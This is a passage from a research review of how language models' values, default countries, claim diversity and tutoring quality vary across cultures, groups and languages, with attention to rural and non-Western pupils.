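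There is less evidence that the default lean has changed. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' test on twelve models. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, were all in the self-expression half. That half covers more than the West, however, and the models varied widely within it. GPT-4o scored 3.66 on this axis, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.28. Sonnet 4.6 was the only recent large model in the group, so the results are better evidence about older and smaller models than about the newest ones.

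### Internet use, education and income

*Implicit bias in digital health* (Gao, Feng and Jahng, 2025) compares models with groups of people within countries, so its evidence bears more directly on rural learners than national averages do. The researchers put 42 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, 100 times each, in English and Chinese. One question was whether the government should put higher health spending ahead of lower taxes, but others concerned health only indirectly. The researchers used the similarity score explained above.

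Every model except Gemini matched internet users significantly better than non-users in both languages. In English, GPT-5's typical score was 0.63 for users and 0.58 for non-users. All four models also matched people with a university education better than people without one (0.65 and 0.58 for GPT-5 in English). The pattern for income was weaker. Qwen 3 was closer to middle- and high-income respondents than to poor ones in both languages, GPT-5 only in English, and the other two models in neither.

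These gaps are consistent but fairly small. On a two-option question that divides the public evenly, a shift in the model's answers from 89/11 to 93/7 would be enough to lower the score from about 0.63 to 0.58. Part of the gap could also reflect how much each group's members agree with one another. The models gave their most common answer more than 80% of the time on average, so a group that mostly agreed on that answer would score higher than one that favoured it narrowly.

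Gao and colleagues did not separate rural respondents from urban ones. They point out that people who do not use the internet are often older, poorer or more remote, so rural people are probably more common among the worst-matched respondents. But a village teacher with a smartphone and a degree belongs to both of the better-matched groups. Age is another reason for caution, since most of the models matched people over 50 better than younger people, even though older people tend to be online less. The paper's account of its method also contains a mistake, because it dates the tests to May 2024, before GPT-5 existed.

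*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a newer and much larger comparison, found similar gaps by education and income. It compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, using 47 questions from the European Social Survey and measuring how many steps apart two answers were on the scale. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and more educated people, and to those of people in the more Western countries of Europe.

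Wightman and colleagues also found that a person's country explained about as much of the variation in scores as 15 personal characteristics together, and that combining the two explained considerably more than either alone. A model can therefore fit someone badly because of where they live, their education and income, or both. Both reasons probably apply to a poor villager in a country far from those that the models match best, though a survey of Europe and Israel cannot establish that.

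### Whether the answers are stable enough to measure

A survey score is unreliable if it depends on details that should not matter, such as the order of the answer options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five models released in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, and either reversed the order of the options or told the models to reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison. A researcher who reversed a list running from "very important" to "not at all important" could therefore conclude that the model resembles a different country.

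The answer options offered to a model can also create an apparent bias. Other researchers had made GPT-4o choose between lives in different countries and reported that it valued some more than others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they gave it a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Nguyen and Ahmad changed the tone of the system prompt from neutral to friendly or combative. This moved Mistral-7B, a small open model, by 2.4 units on the map, which is similar to the distance between some countries. It hardly moved one of the Qwen models. Larger models were not always steadier. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings.

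Nguyen and Ahmad's main result is that, for 42% of the combinations of model and question, the model's answers varied more across repetitions and rewordings (noise) than the twelve models differed from each other (signal). If all twelve gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be tiny and the test would fail, even if that answer were far from what most Jordanians think. The result is therefore a good reason not to rank models by their closeness to a country, but a weaker reason to doubt a lean that nearly all of them share. Even a shift of 2.4 units would be little more than half the 4.1-unit distance between GPT-4o and Jordan.

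Khan and colleagues also found that cultural prompting failed, which seems to contradict the results from the map. When they told models to answer as people from a given country, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a software-optimised prompt, the ratio was still 1.9. Averaging probably explains some of this distance. If two countries average 2.4 and 2.6 on a four-point scale, they are 0.2 apart, but a model that has to pick a whole number will be at least 0.4 from both. The map tests also combine ten questions into two coordinates, so errors on different questions can cancel out. A model may therefore place a country accurately on the map and still be wrong about a particular issue, as in the example about Russia and sex outside marriage.

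### Language as a clue to culture

Few pupils state their nationality when they ask a question, so the language they write in may be a chatbot's only clue to their culture. Rystrøm and colleagues used language as the cue in their test, asking models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine how ten random people would answer a question. They then compared the share in favour with the real share among speakers of that language. Models that gave similar answers when asked again tended to match people's values more closely, and this consistency predicted the match better than language skills did. However, all the models were less consistent than the human samples.

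Language does have some effect. In the study by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3's match with Chinese respondents rose from 0.47 in English to 0.60 in Chinese, but GPT-5's match with Americans was almost the same in both languages. Language can also change practical advice. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) described a friend who had no energy and could not concentrate, and asked how likely the model would be to recommend a therapist, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o's average answer was 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and DeepSeek-V3's was 70 and 46. Jia and colleagues cite earlier research that found a similar difference in Chinese–English bilinguals' attitudes to mental health, but their own test used only one short description and two models that are no longer current.

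Writing to a model in a particular language can thus shift its answers without making them typical of that language's speakers. This is true even of models built for a particular region, such as the Hindi models described earlier.

### Why some researchers still use surveys

Researchers who still use surveys have changed their methods to address some of these criticisms. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings and saw no systematic pattern in how wording affected the answers. Daryani and colleagues asked for percentages instead of a single choice and repeated each question ten times. They cite a 2026 study by Liu, Kaneko and Chu in which the percentages models gave before and after rewording correlated above 0.96. This suggests that the overall pattern of answers stays similar after rewording, though individual answers could still change.

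Models may also have seen the World Values Survey and its results in training and be repeating them from memory. Wightman and colleagues chose the European Social Survey partly for this reason. Gao and colleagues reply that memorised answers would not easily explain why models match some groups better than others. Humans, like models, respond differently when the order or number of options changes. Khan and colleagues say their results do not make surveys fundamentally invalid.

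The general lean is the best-supported finding, because it appears across different surveys, scoring methods and companies' models. Precise claims, such as that GPT-4o is closer to Finland than to the Netherlands, are much weaker because they rest on small differences in distance that a change of wording could reverse.

### What a survey score says about a fractions tutor

A tutor that spends nearly all its time on fractions has little reason to express a view on religion, authority or the role of women, so its survey score has almost no bearing on most of its lessons. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in ordinary conversations. Published scores also come from testing the model without the tutor's instructions. If the tone of a system prompt can change a model's position on the map, a full page of teaching instructions might too.

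The score matters more when a pupil strays from the lesson. A girl might ask the fractions tutor whether she needs mathematics if her family expects her to marry young, and the reply would involve the kinds of values that the surveys cover. The same applies to a tutor that also teaches health or civics. A low match with the pupil's country would be a reason to test such conversations directly.

A higher score for matching survey answers is not always better. In a country where most adults say men make better business executives than women, a tutor could raise its score by telling girls the same. Durmus and colleagues say they set out to measure whose opinions a model reflects, not to prescribe whose it should reflect. A developer has to decide separately when a tutor should follow local opinion, describe several positions or disagree.

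The surveys also don't cover the word problems in a fractions lesson, such as whether they divide a pizza or a flatbread. To find this out, a developer has to generate many lessons and read them.

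## Which places, groups and claims appear in the models' answers

Some researchers let models reply freely, instead of choosing from a survey's fixed options, and record which country's facts, how many different claims and which social groups appear in the replies. Free replies are closer to what a learner reads, although few of the questions came from actual lessons.

### Which country a model assumes

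The correct answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" depends on the country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 such questions without naming a country. Some are about school, such as how many years of education are compulsory and at what age children formally start learning to read. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages, including Hindi and Indonesian, and recorded the correct answers for each country with at least a million native speakers of the language.

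Each model replied once to every question in every language, with no other instructions. Another model checked which of the recorded answers each reply contained, and its results matched those of human checkers on 92% of a sample of 80.

The global bias score measures how far the replies lean towards the United States. Simply counting US answers would exaggerate the lean, since some of them are also right elsewhere. In the dataset, for example, the legal drinking age is 21 in both the United States and Indonesia. The score therefore subtracts the overlap:

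global bias = share of replies containing the US answer − share expected from overlap

The expected share is the fraction of a language's countries that have the same answer as the United States, averaged over all the questions. Across the 11 languages other than English, the expected share was 26% and the actual share was 50%, so the average score was 0.24. Individual models' scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

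US answers appeared in several ways, some much worse for a learner than others.

| What the reply did | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added the US answer beside a correct local one | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for the international phone code, a model listed the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
| Chose an answer that is right in the US and only some of the language's countries | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gave 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number |
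| Replaced the local answer with the US one | 6.5% | Asked in French when the constitution was signed, a model gave the date of the US Constitution |
| Explained the local answer by comparison with the US | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model compared Spanish with English |

The most common type, a reply that lists several countries' answers, is fairly harmless. A pupil who gets the Korean code along with two others still has the right answer, and listing several countries is reasonable when the question names none. The score counts only whether the US answer appears, so a reply listing ten countries scores the same as one listing just the US and the learner's own. The 6.5% of replies that gave only the US answer are more serious, because a pupil who doesn't already know the local fact has no reason to doubt them.

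The lean toward US answers also depended on the topic. On questions about a country's institutions and infrastructure, which include the two about schooling, US answers appeared in 41% of replies, while overlap would explain only 10%. On questions about law, they appeared in 59% of replies, and overlap would explain 54%. A civics tutor is therefore at more risk of giving US answers than these averages suggest.

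A separate regional bias score compares countries that share a language. It divides a country's share of the matches in the model's replies by its share of the matches in the recorded answers. For example, if answers valid in Honduras made up 4% of the matches in a model's Spanish replies but 5% of those in the recorded answers, Honduras would score 0.8. A country that scores above 1 appears too often, and one that scores below 1 too rarely.

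In Spanish, the models over-represented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. In French, they favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Countries with more speakers of the language generally scored higher, but ten times as many speakers added only about 0.19 to the score. Population accounted for about 41% of the variation between countries. The models under-represented the Democratic Republic of the Congo even though it has more people than France, but many of those people don't speak French. The amount of text from each country is a likely reason for the differences, but Mor-Lan and colleagues did not test this.

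After open models were fine-tuned to follow instructions, they scored higher on US bias but distributed their answers more evenly among countries sharing a language. They also listed more answers per question, and the models whose lists grew most tended to gain the most US bias. A plausible explanation is that this training rewards replies that cover several possibilities, and the United States is usually one of them.

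Naming the country removes the ambiguity but not every error. When the researchers named it, the more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were the US answer. Better models did not necessarily give more US answers in total.

About 18% of replies contained none of the recorded answers. Some were refusals or vague answers. A reply that only asked where the learner lived would also fall into this group, though it might be the best reply. Models that gave fewer definite answers tended to have lower US bias, so a low bias score doesn't always mean good local knowledge. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have since been superseded. The test included no indigenous African languages, so it doesn't cover many of the learners whom Yiya and similar services teach.

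### How many different claims a model makes

A tutoring chatbot might set its answers in the right country and still give every pupil the same account of that country's history. To measure this, a researcher has to ask the model about one subject many times and count the different claims in its answers.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) examined replies from 27 models on 155 topics. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision. Thirty of the topics were general, such as democracy or renewable energy. The other 125 were people and events associated with 12 countries, including B. R. Ambedkar for India and the Tigray War for Ethiopia. The researchers inserted each topic into the same 200 requests, such as "write me an essay about [topic]". The models produced 1.7 million replies.

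A language model then split the replies into about 70 million separate claims, working through three sentences at a time. Software grouped claims that meant the same thing, putting two together only if each implied the other. This is stricter than checking whether they use similar words. For example, a claim that Claude Shannon founded information theory and a denial of it belong in different groups, but software that measures similarity would rate them as almost identical because they share nearly all their words.

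The final step was to score the variety of the groups with Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat. The formula is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is the share of all the claims that belong to each group. Suppose that two models each make four different claims about a topic:

- If all four are equally common, each share is 0.25. The sum is 4 × 0.25 × 1.386 = 1.386, and exp(1.386) = 4.
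- If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 0.941, and exp(0.941) ≈ 2.6.

Both models can produce all four claims, but the second repeats one so often that its answers are only as varied as if it made about 2.6 claims equally often. A score twice as high means twice the effective variety, so the scores are easy to compare.

Sample size can distort the comparison. A few hundred claims may include nearly everything a repetitive model would produce, while a varied model would still be producing new claims. The researchers therefore estimated how much of each model's possible range of claims its sample covered, mainly from the proportion of claims that appeared only once. If 100 of 1,000 claims appeared only once, for example, coverage would be about 90%. They then trimmed the samples to about the same coverage.

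#### Newer models and web search

Variety in the models' answers has generally increased since late 2022. It rose with each generation in most model families, with Qwen as the exception, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest jumps. This is evidence against the view that models are becoming more uniform, and it weakens the assumption in Peterson's model that AI stays in the middle of the range.

Every model's answers were less varied than ordinary web search results. The researchers took up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic and processed the text in the same way. Search scored 3,110 on average, about 19% higher than the best model, GPT-5, which scored 2,621. The real gap is probably larger, because the search sample had lower coverage than the models' samples.

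The comparison pools everything in 40 web pages and everything in 200 replies, so it describes what a large group of people could find together. One reply contained about 40 claims on average, so a pupil who asks once sees a tiny fraction of GPT-5's range. A pupil who opens one web page likewise sees a tiny fraction of Google's. The totals are more relevant to a class that shares its answers, and matter little for a pupil who has no web connection and so can't choose search.

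Retrieval narrowed the gap. When Wright and colleagues gave the models passages from the top 20 search results, diversity rose by about 656 from an average of 940. A tutoring chatbot that could search only one textbook would have far less to draw on.

Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones scored about 219 higher and large ones about 186 lower. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more, which could make their replies to similar requests more alike. But these size categories cover only models with up to 72 billion parameters, and OpenAI does not disclose the size of GPT-5, which ranked first. This result is not a good reason for a school to choose a small model.

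The diversity score also calls for caution because it counts false claims as well as true ones. A model that invents a different date in every reply scores as more diverse than one that gives the right date each time. If small models make more mistakes, that could partly explain their higher scores. Wright and colleagues say that diversity has to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance, which they did not measure.

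### Whose account a learner hears

A model could make thousands of different claims about India and take all of them from British and American writers. Wright and colleagues checked for this in eight countries with active local-language Wikipedias. They matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles on the same topics in English and in local languages, then measured the diversity of the matched claims. English Wikipedia was significantly better represented for five countries, and the difference was not significant for the other three.

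The researchers wrote all the requests in English, which would be expected to produce some lean towards English accounts. A pupil asking in Hindi or Portuguese might get a different version. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference the language makes, using questions a pupil might well ask, such as who invented the radio. They chose 21 inventions and discoveries that more than one country claims, and in June 2026 collected 75,896 replies in 12 languages from 11 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

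The models named Alexander Popov, whom Russia credits with inventing radio, in 85% of the relevant Russian replies but only about half of those in other languages. They named Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, 19 percentage points more often in Chinese than in other languages. Alexander Graham Bell and Isaac Newton appeared in 98% to 100% of replies in every language. Russian pupils therefore hear about both Popov and Bell, but American pupils may not hear about Popov.

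In this study, only 4.6% of replies gave one inventor as settled fact without mentioning a rival, and 60.5% treated the question as fully open. But roughly four-fifths of the questions named two candidates, as in "Who invented X, A or B?", which encourages the model to discuss both. A pupil who asks who invented the telephone, without naming candidates, might get a single name more often.

Asking in a local language therefore seems to recover some of the local account, at least for languages with a written national history. All 12 of these languages are official in some country and have a substantial written literature. There is no evidence here that a question in Leb-lango would produce a Ugandan version of events. Pupils at English-medium schools may also ask in English, whatever they speak at home.

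The learner's location can also matter. Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, and retrieval added more variety for topics from the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics from the other countries. The gain was greater where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73).

A study of news suggests that searching from the learner's own country only partly solves this problem. In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) queried three search engines and four chatbots with web access on 1,901 recent events in nine countries. For users in the country asking in its main language, only 41.3% of the search engines' news sources were domestic, and the chatbots' share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where domestic sources made up more than half in every system.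 Countries with more registered websites generally had a larger share of domestic sources.

Most of the shortfall was therefore already present in ordinary search, and the chatbots made it somewhat worse. For questions in local languages, though, Grok drew on a wider range of outlets than the search engines did. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and findings about news sources may not apply to sources on school topics such as photosynthesis. Still, a tutor with live web search will probably use plenty of foreign material even when it knows where the pupil is.

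### Narrowness inside one country

Comparisons between countries can't show which groups within a country appear in the answers. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) examined this in India, where caste and religion strongly shape ceremonies for births, weddings and deaths. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 short stories about these events in four states, and compared the characters with census figures. In half of the requests, they asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant.

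The Indian government lists three broad groups as disadvantaged: Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. The study calls everyone else the General castes. In stories about births, the General castes' share exceeded their share of the population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 points in Uttar Pradesh. In stories about deaths in Uttar Pradesh, the gap was 57 points. Hindus, already the majority, were also over-represented in every state.

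Seth and colleagues then gave the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. In stories about births in Rajasthan, asking for a different story brought the castes close to their real proportions, but in Uttar Pradesh the General castes remained far over-represented. The requests did little to improve the representation of religions in three of the four states. In Odisha, they produced more stories about tribal communities, but these often used the word "tribal" without naming a tribe.

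Some of the added variety was also false. About 18% of the caste names in the Odisha stories appear not to exist, compared with 2% to 5% in the other states. Marriages between castes were much more common in the stories than in real life, roughly as common as if the bride's and groom's castes had been picked at random. The model seems to have produced a standard story with the group names swapped, which reflects little of how the groups live. A pupil from a small community who asks for a story about people like her could therefore get one that describes a ceremony nobody performs.

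Seth and colleagues suspect that the model exaggerates majorities in its training text, as squaring the probabilities did in the earlier example. They point out that Muslims were almost absent from the stories even though plenty of digital text is by and about Indian Muslims. This suggests that their explanation is right but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI does not publish the training data and a census counts the people who live in a state, not those who write about it. The study also tested only one model, now old, and used only English prompts.

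Newer models still treat some parts of India as the norm. For *Common to Whom?* (2026), Madhusudan, More and colleagues asked people in five regions of the country about everyday life. They kept 515 questions on which at least four of the five participants in at least one region agreed. Every region had an agreed answer to 132 of these questions, but that answer was the same across all five regions for only 52 (39%). For example, when asked when shops most often offer discounts, people in the north said Diwali, people in the east said Durga Puja, and people in the south said both Diwali and Pongal. A word problem about a Diwali sale therefore suits some Indian pupils better than others.

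The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question named the region, the models gave fully correct answers only 13% to 21% of the time, but only 11% to 18% of answers were outright wrong. Most of the rest contained the right idea with missing or extra details. In a sample of Claude's partly correct answers, the usual fault was extra detail.

In a multiple-choice version that did not name a region, all eight models favoured answers from central and northern India. They chose central Indian answers 25% to 46% more often than chance would predict, and most chose eastern and western answers less often than chance would predict. The researchers suggest this is because Hindi, the main language of the north and centre, dominates Indian-language text online. A tutor adapted for "India" could therefore replace an American default with a north Indian one.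 That would be an improvement for a pupil in Uttar Pradesh, but it is less clear that it would be for a pupil in Odisha.

### What the counts leave out about rural life

None of these studies compares a country's villages with its cities. The questions in *Location Not Found* could not detect a preference for city life, because a country's currency and emergency number are usually the same in villages and cities. Wright and colleagues chose people and events with reasonably good English Wikipedia articles, which excludes anyone known only in their own district. None of their 155 topics is about growing crops or keeping animals.

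Regional studies get a little closer to rural life. "Village" was one of the characteristic words in GPT-4 Turbo's stories about deaths, so rural settings appeared, but Seth and colleagues did not check whether the details of village life were right. Madhusudan and colleagues recruited five people per region through an online platform, and warn that their participants were probably more connected and more comfortable in English than most Indians. Rural customs may differ from the answers they collected, so a model could score perfectly on their test and still be wrong about a village in the same region.

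Research on images hints that models default to urban scenes. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that two image generators asked for the "USA" drew mainly dense urban scenes, very different from what they drew for Alaska or Arizona. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on describing street photographs. It found that descriptions written without a cultural instruction were closest to those written from a European or North American perspective. The photographs came from cities and towns, so the study contains little about the countryside. Neither result shows what a text tutor would put in a lesson.

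A direct test would not be hard to design. A researcher could ask a tutor for 1,000 percentage problems without specifying a setting, count how many take place in shopping centres, weekly markets or fields, and compare the counts with where the country's pupils live. Checking whether the fields and markets are realistic would take more work. The annotators for *Location Not Found* could look up a country's school-leaving age or tax year online, but for many villages nobody has written down when people plant, what they pay at the market or how they measure land, so the researcher would have to go there and ask.

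## How well models tutor in different languages and school curricula

Besides knowing local facts, such as Spain's emergency number, a good tutoring chatbot has to work out what a pupil has misunderstood, respond to that mistake and lead the pupil to the answer without giving it away. Researchers have tested these skills in several languages and against a few national curricula, mostly with models from 2024 and 2025.

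### Four teaching tasks in nine languages

The broadest test is by Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models for Education Reliable Across Languages?* They covered English, Mandarin, Hindi, Arabic, German, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech, and set the models four tasks:

1. **Spotting a misconception.** The model sees a multiple-choice mathematics question, a pupil's wrong answer and four possible misconceptions. If the pupil thinks the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4 is 4, the model should pick the option about confusing factors with multiples. Guessing would score 25%.
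2. **Choosing feedback.** The model picks the comment that fits the pupil's mistake from four that teachers might give. A pupil who thinks that a film starting at 8.50 pm and lasting 2 hours 52 minutes ends at 11.02 pm needs a reminder that an hour has 60 minutes, not 100.
3. **Tutoring.** The model teaches a weaker model, which plays a pupil with a wrong solution and has orders not to give it up without a good reason.
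4. **Grading translations.** The model rates two translations of a sentence, one of which contains a random wrong word. It succeeds if it gives that one the lower mark.

One version of *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* covers six languages besides English and reports scores for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Command-A. The table shows the six models' average score in each language when their instructions were in English, beside that language's share of Common Crawl in March 2025.

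| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Spotting misconceptions | Choosing feedback | Tutoring | Grading translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 96% | 41% | 81% | not tested |
| Farsi | 0.74% | 92% | 34% | 69% | 95% |
| Arabic | 0.68% | 92% | 35% | 75% | 99% |
| Ukrainian | 0.62% | 94% | 36% | 75% | 97% |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 92% | 36% | 74% | 83% |
| Czech | 0.10% | 95% | 37% | 33% | 98% |
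| Telugu | 0.02% | 90% | 31% | 37% | 53% |

The models spotted misconceptions about equally well in every language. Even in Telugu, an Indian language with about 96 million speakers, they were right 90% of the time. They chose feedback poorly in every language, including English. They tended to pick the comment written for the correct answer, on the grounds that it would give the pupil the most information. A real pupil would then get an explanation that ignored the mistake.

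The tutoring conversations produced some of the largest gaps. The tutoring score combines S, the share of conversations in which the pupil reached the answer, with A, the share in which the pupil reached it before the tutor revealed it:

tutoring score = 2 × S × A ÷ (S + A)

With GPT-4o as the tutor, the pupil reached the answer in 96% of English conversations, and the tutor revealed it first in 2.5%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives an A of 93.5%, and the score was 94.7%. In Telugu, the pupil reached the answer in 77.5% of conversations, but the tutor revealed it first in 40.5%, so A was 37% and the score was 50.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet revealed most answers in every language, including 84% in English, so its low scores have little to do with language.

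The researchers did not translate the problems for the tutoring task, so poor translation is unlikely to explain these gaps. However, the weaker model playing the pupil also had to work in Telugu, which would not be a difficulty for a child who speaks it at home. The other tasks used machine translations, which the researchers found harder to follow than the English originals. GPT-4o still spotted 95% of misconceptions in Telugu, so those translations were at least usable. The tasks also did not describe the pupil, although doing so can change a model's answer.

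### How closely the scores follow the training data

Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that performance "somewhat" follows a language's share of training data. Their overall averages, which exclude translation grading but include runs with translated instructions, were 70.9% for English, 67.8% for Ukrainian, 67.4% for Arabic, 66.2% for Farsi, 63.1% for Hindi, 55.3% for Czech and 49.7% for Telugu. This ranking is close to the order of the languages' shares of Common Crawl.

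Scores are far from proportional to the amount of text available in each language, though. English has about 63 times as much text in Common Crawl as Arabic but scored only 3.5 points higher, while Arabic has 34 times as much as Telugu and scored 17.7 points higher. A moderate amount of text may therefore be enough for most of these tasks, and performance may fall steeply below that amount. Seven languages are too few to establish where the fall begins.

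Mandarin and German fit the pattern less well. *Per-language accuracy data for Hindi, Mandarin, and Arabic* (2026), a summary of the version with eight languages besides English, lists averages of 64.6% for Mandarin and 66.8% for German. Both are below Arabic's average, although Chinese has nearly the same share of web pages as English by OBDILCI's count.

Czech may be another exception. The study's table lists 566 million Czech Wikipedia articles, an obvious slip for 566,000, and the 0.10% it gives for Czech's share of Common Crawl could be a slip too. If the true share is 1.0%, Czech has a larger share than any of the other five non-English languages in the table but the second-worst average score. Its average is low mainly because of the tutoring task. In the conversations the researchers read, the models switched between formal and informal Czech so often that it was distracting. The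 researchers also suggest that classroom Czech is distinctive and rarely appears online. If so, the web could hold plenty of Czech news and forum posts but very little of what teachers say to children.

Results also varied by model. Low scores from Mistral Large and Command-A accounted for much of the poor Telugu average, and Command-A does not officially support the language. According to the published version of the study, some models perform at more or less the same level across all the languages. This is true of GPT-4o's scores for spotting misconceptions, but its tutoring score fell by about half in both Telugu and Czech.

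The language of the operator's instructions also affected the results. Excluding the tutoring task, models averaged 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones. Mistral Large spotted 90% of misconceptions in Telugu with English instructions but 36% with Telugu ones. The researchers checked the translated instructions, but a teacher writing directly in Telugu might have phrased them better. For now, an operator building a Telugu tutor with one of these models would probably do best to write the system prompt in English and test the Telugu answers.

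Smaller studies have found similar results. Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, asked Llama 3.1 models factual questions suitable for middle and high school pupils. The answers were less truthful and contained more unnecessary information in rarer languages. *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?* tested models on mathematics support. Results were best in English, followed by German and French at about the same level, and worst in Luxembourgish. Luxembourgish also used the most tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies usually charge for) and had the longest delays. A tutor for speakers of a small language could therefore be slower, less reliable and more expensive to run.

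### Nepal's science and mathematics curriculum

Nepal is the setting for the most detailed test against a national school curriculum. Acharya and colleagues took science and mathematics questions for grades 5 to 10 from textbooks that Nepal's Curriculum Development Centre had approved, and put them to four models. People familiar with the curriculum then marked each answer pass or fail on seven criteria:

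- It addresses the whole question and follows any instructions.
- Its facts are correct.
- Its language is clear and suits the pupil's grade.
- Its examples relate to life in Nepal.
- It holds the pupil's interest.
- It contains nothing harmful.
- The solution and every step leading to it are correct.

The table gives the share of answers that passed three of these, and the overall average for all seven.

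| Model | Relevant to Nepal | Clear | Correct solution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

These results do not fit a simple account of Western bias. Two American companies made the models with the most relevant examples, and two Chinese companies made the others. GPT-4o, whose default values were closer to Finland's than to those of most other countries, gave examples suited to Nepal in 98% of its answers. The ranking does not rule out an effect of training text, because the Chinese models may also have learned from a lot of English text.

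The wording of the questions may have raised the scores. One sample question asks for an explanation of photosynthesis using plants from the Terai, Nepal's southern lowlands. Another states a loan amount in Nepalese rupees. A model that follows the wording of such questions will produce something local, but a pupil who types "What is photosynthesis?" gives it no local detail to follow. The study does not report how many questions named a local setting or compare the scores with and without one.

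The relevance criterion was strict, however. Generic examples failed it as well as Western ones, so an explanation about an unspecified shop could fail even if no learner would find it confusing. This means that not all of Kimi K2's failures involved foreign content, although some of its answers referred to Western holidays.

Kimi K2 did worst on relevance in grade 5 mathematics, where 61% of its answers passed. This is worrying because the youngest pupils are probably the least able to translate an unfamiliar example into a familiar one. But the result may rest on few answers. Acharya and colleagues do not give the number of questions, and the unrounded score, 0.6129, matches 19 passes out of 31. If the sample was that small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 76%.

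Grade 5 mathematics also had the lowest average across all the models and criteria, at 0.899, compared with 0.965 for grade 9 mathematics. The models seem to have difficulty explaining simple material simply. About one in 11 of GPT-4o's answers failed because of unclear language, but only one in 46 failed because of irrelevant examples. The graders saw models skip logical steps and use university vocabulary with 10-year-olds.

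Every answer passed the criterion on harmful content, which raises every average and makes the models look slightly better as teachers than they are. Acharya and colleagues also do not report how often the graders agreed with each other, which matters for judgements such as whether an answer holds a pupil's interest. They recommend that schools use these models only as assistants to teachers. They leave tests in Nepali, and tests covering the humanities and social studies, to future work.

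### German mathematics and Vietnamese exams

Two smaller studies cover other curricula but provide less evidence about teaching. Mahran and Simbeck (2025), in *Investigating Bias*, wrote 628 short exercises based on the German mathematics curriculum for grades 2 to 10 and had three models explain the solutions in English, German and Arabic. A panel of three other models ranked the three explanations of each exercise for accuracy, clarity and teaching quality.

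GPT-4o-mini's English explanations ranked first for 493 exercises, and its Arabic explanations for only 38. The gap was much narrower for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 233 first-place rankings for English, 206 for Arabic and 184 for German. Qwen-plus was in between, with 254 for English, 194 for German and 174 for Arabic.

The judges were also language models, so they may have favoured explanations simply because they were in English. Mahran and Simbeck point out that Arabic explanations can be shorter, and that a judge might mistake this for a lack of depth even when the mathematics is right. The study used no human judges, but Arabic-speaking teachers could settle the question by marking a sample. The exercises, such as converting 4,289 millilitres to litres, also deliberately avoided cultural settings, so they don't test a model's choice of examples.

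In *A Pilot Study on the Impact of LLMs on Virtual Tutoring*, Dat, Van Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 540 yes/no questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry for Vietnamese pupils preparing for university entrance exams. They were particularly concerned with rural pupils, because tutoring is expensive and scarce outside the cities. They report that their preliminary results show both benefits and challenges. A tutor needs to get such questions right, but someone guessing would get about half of them right, and a correct answer does not show that the model could explain it to a pupil.

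### Results for newer models

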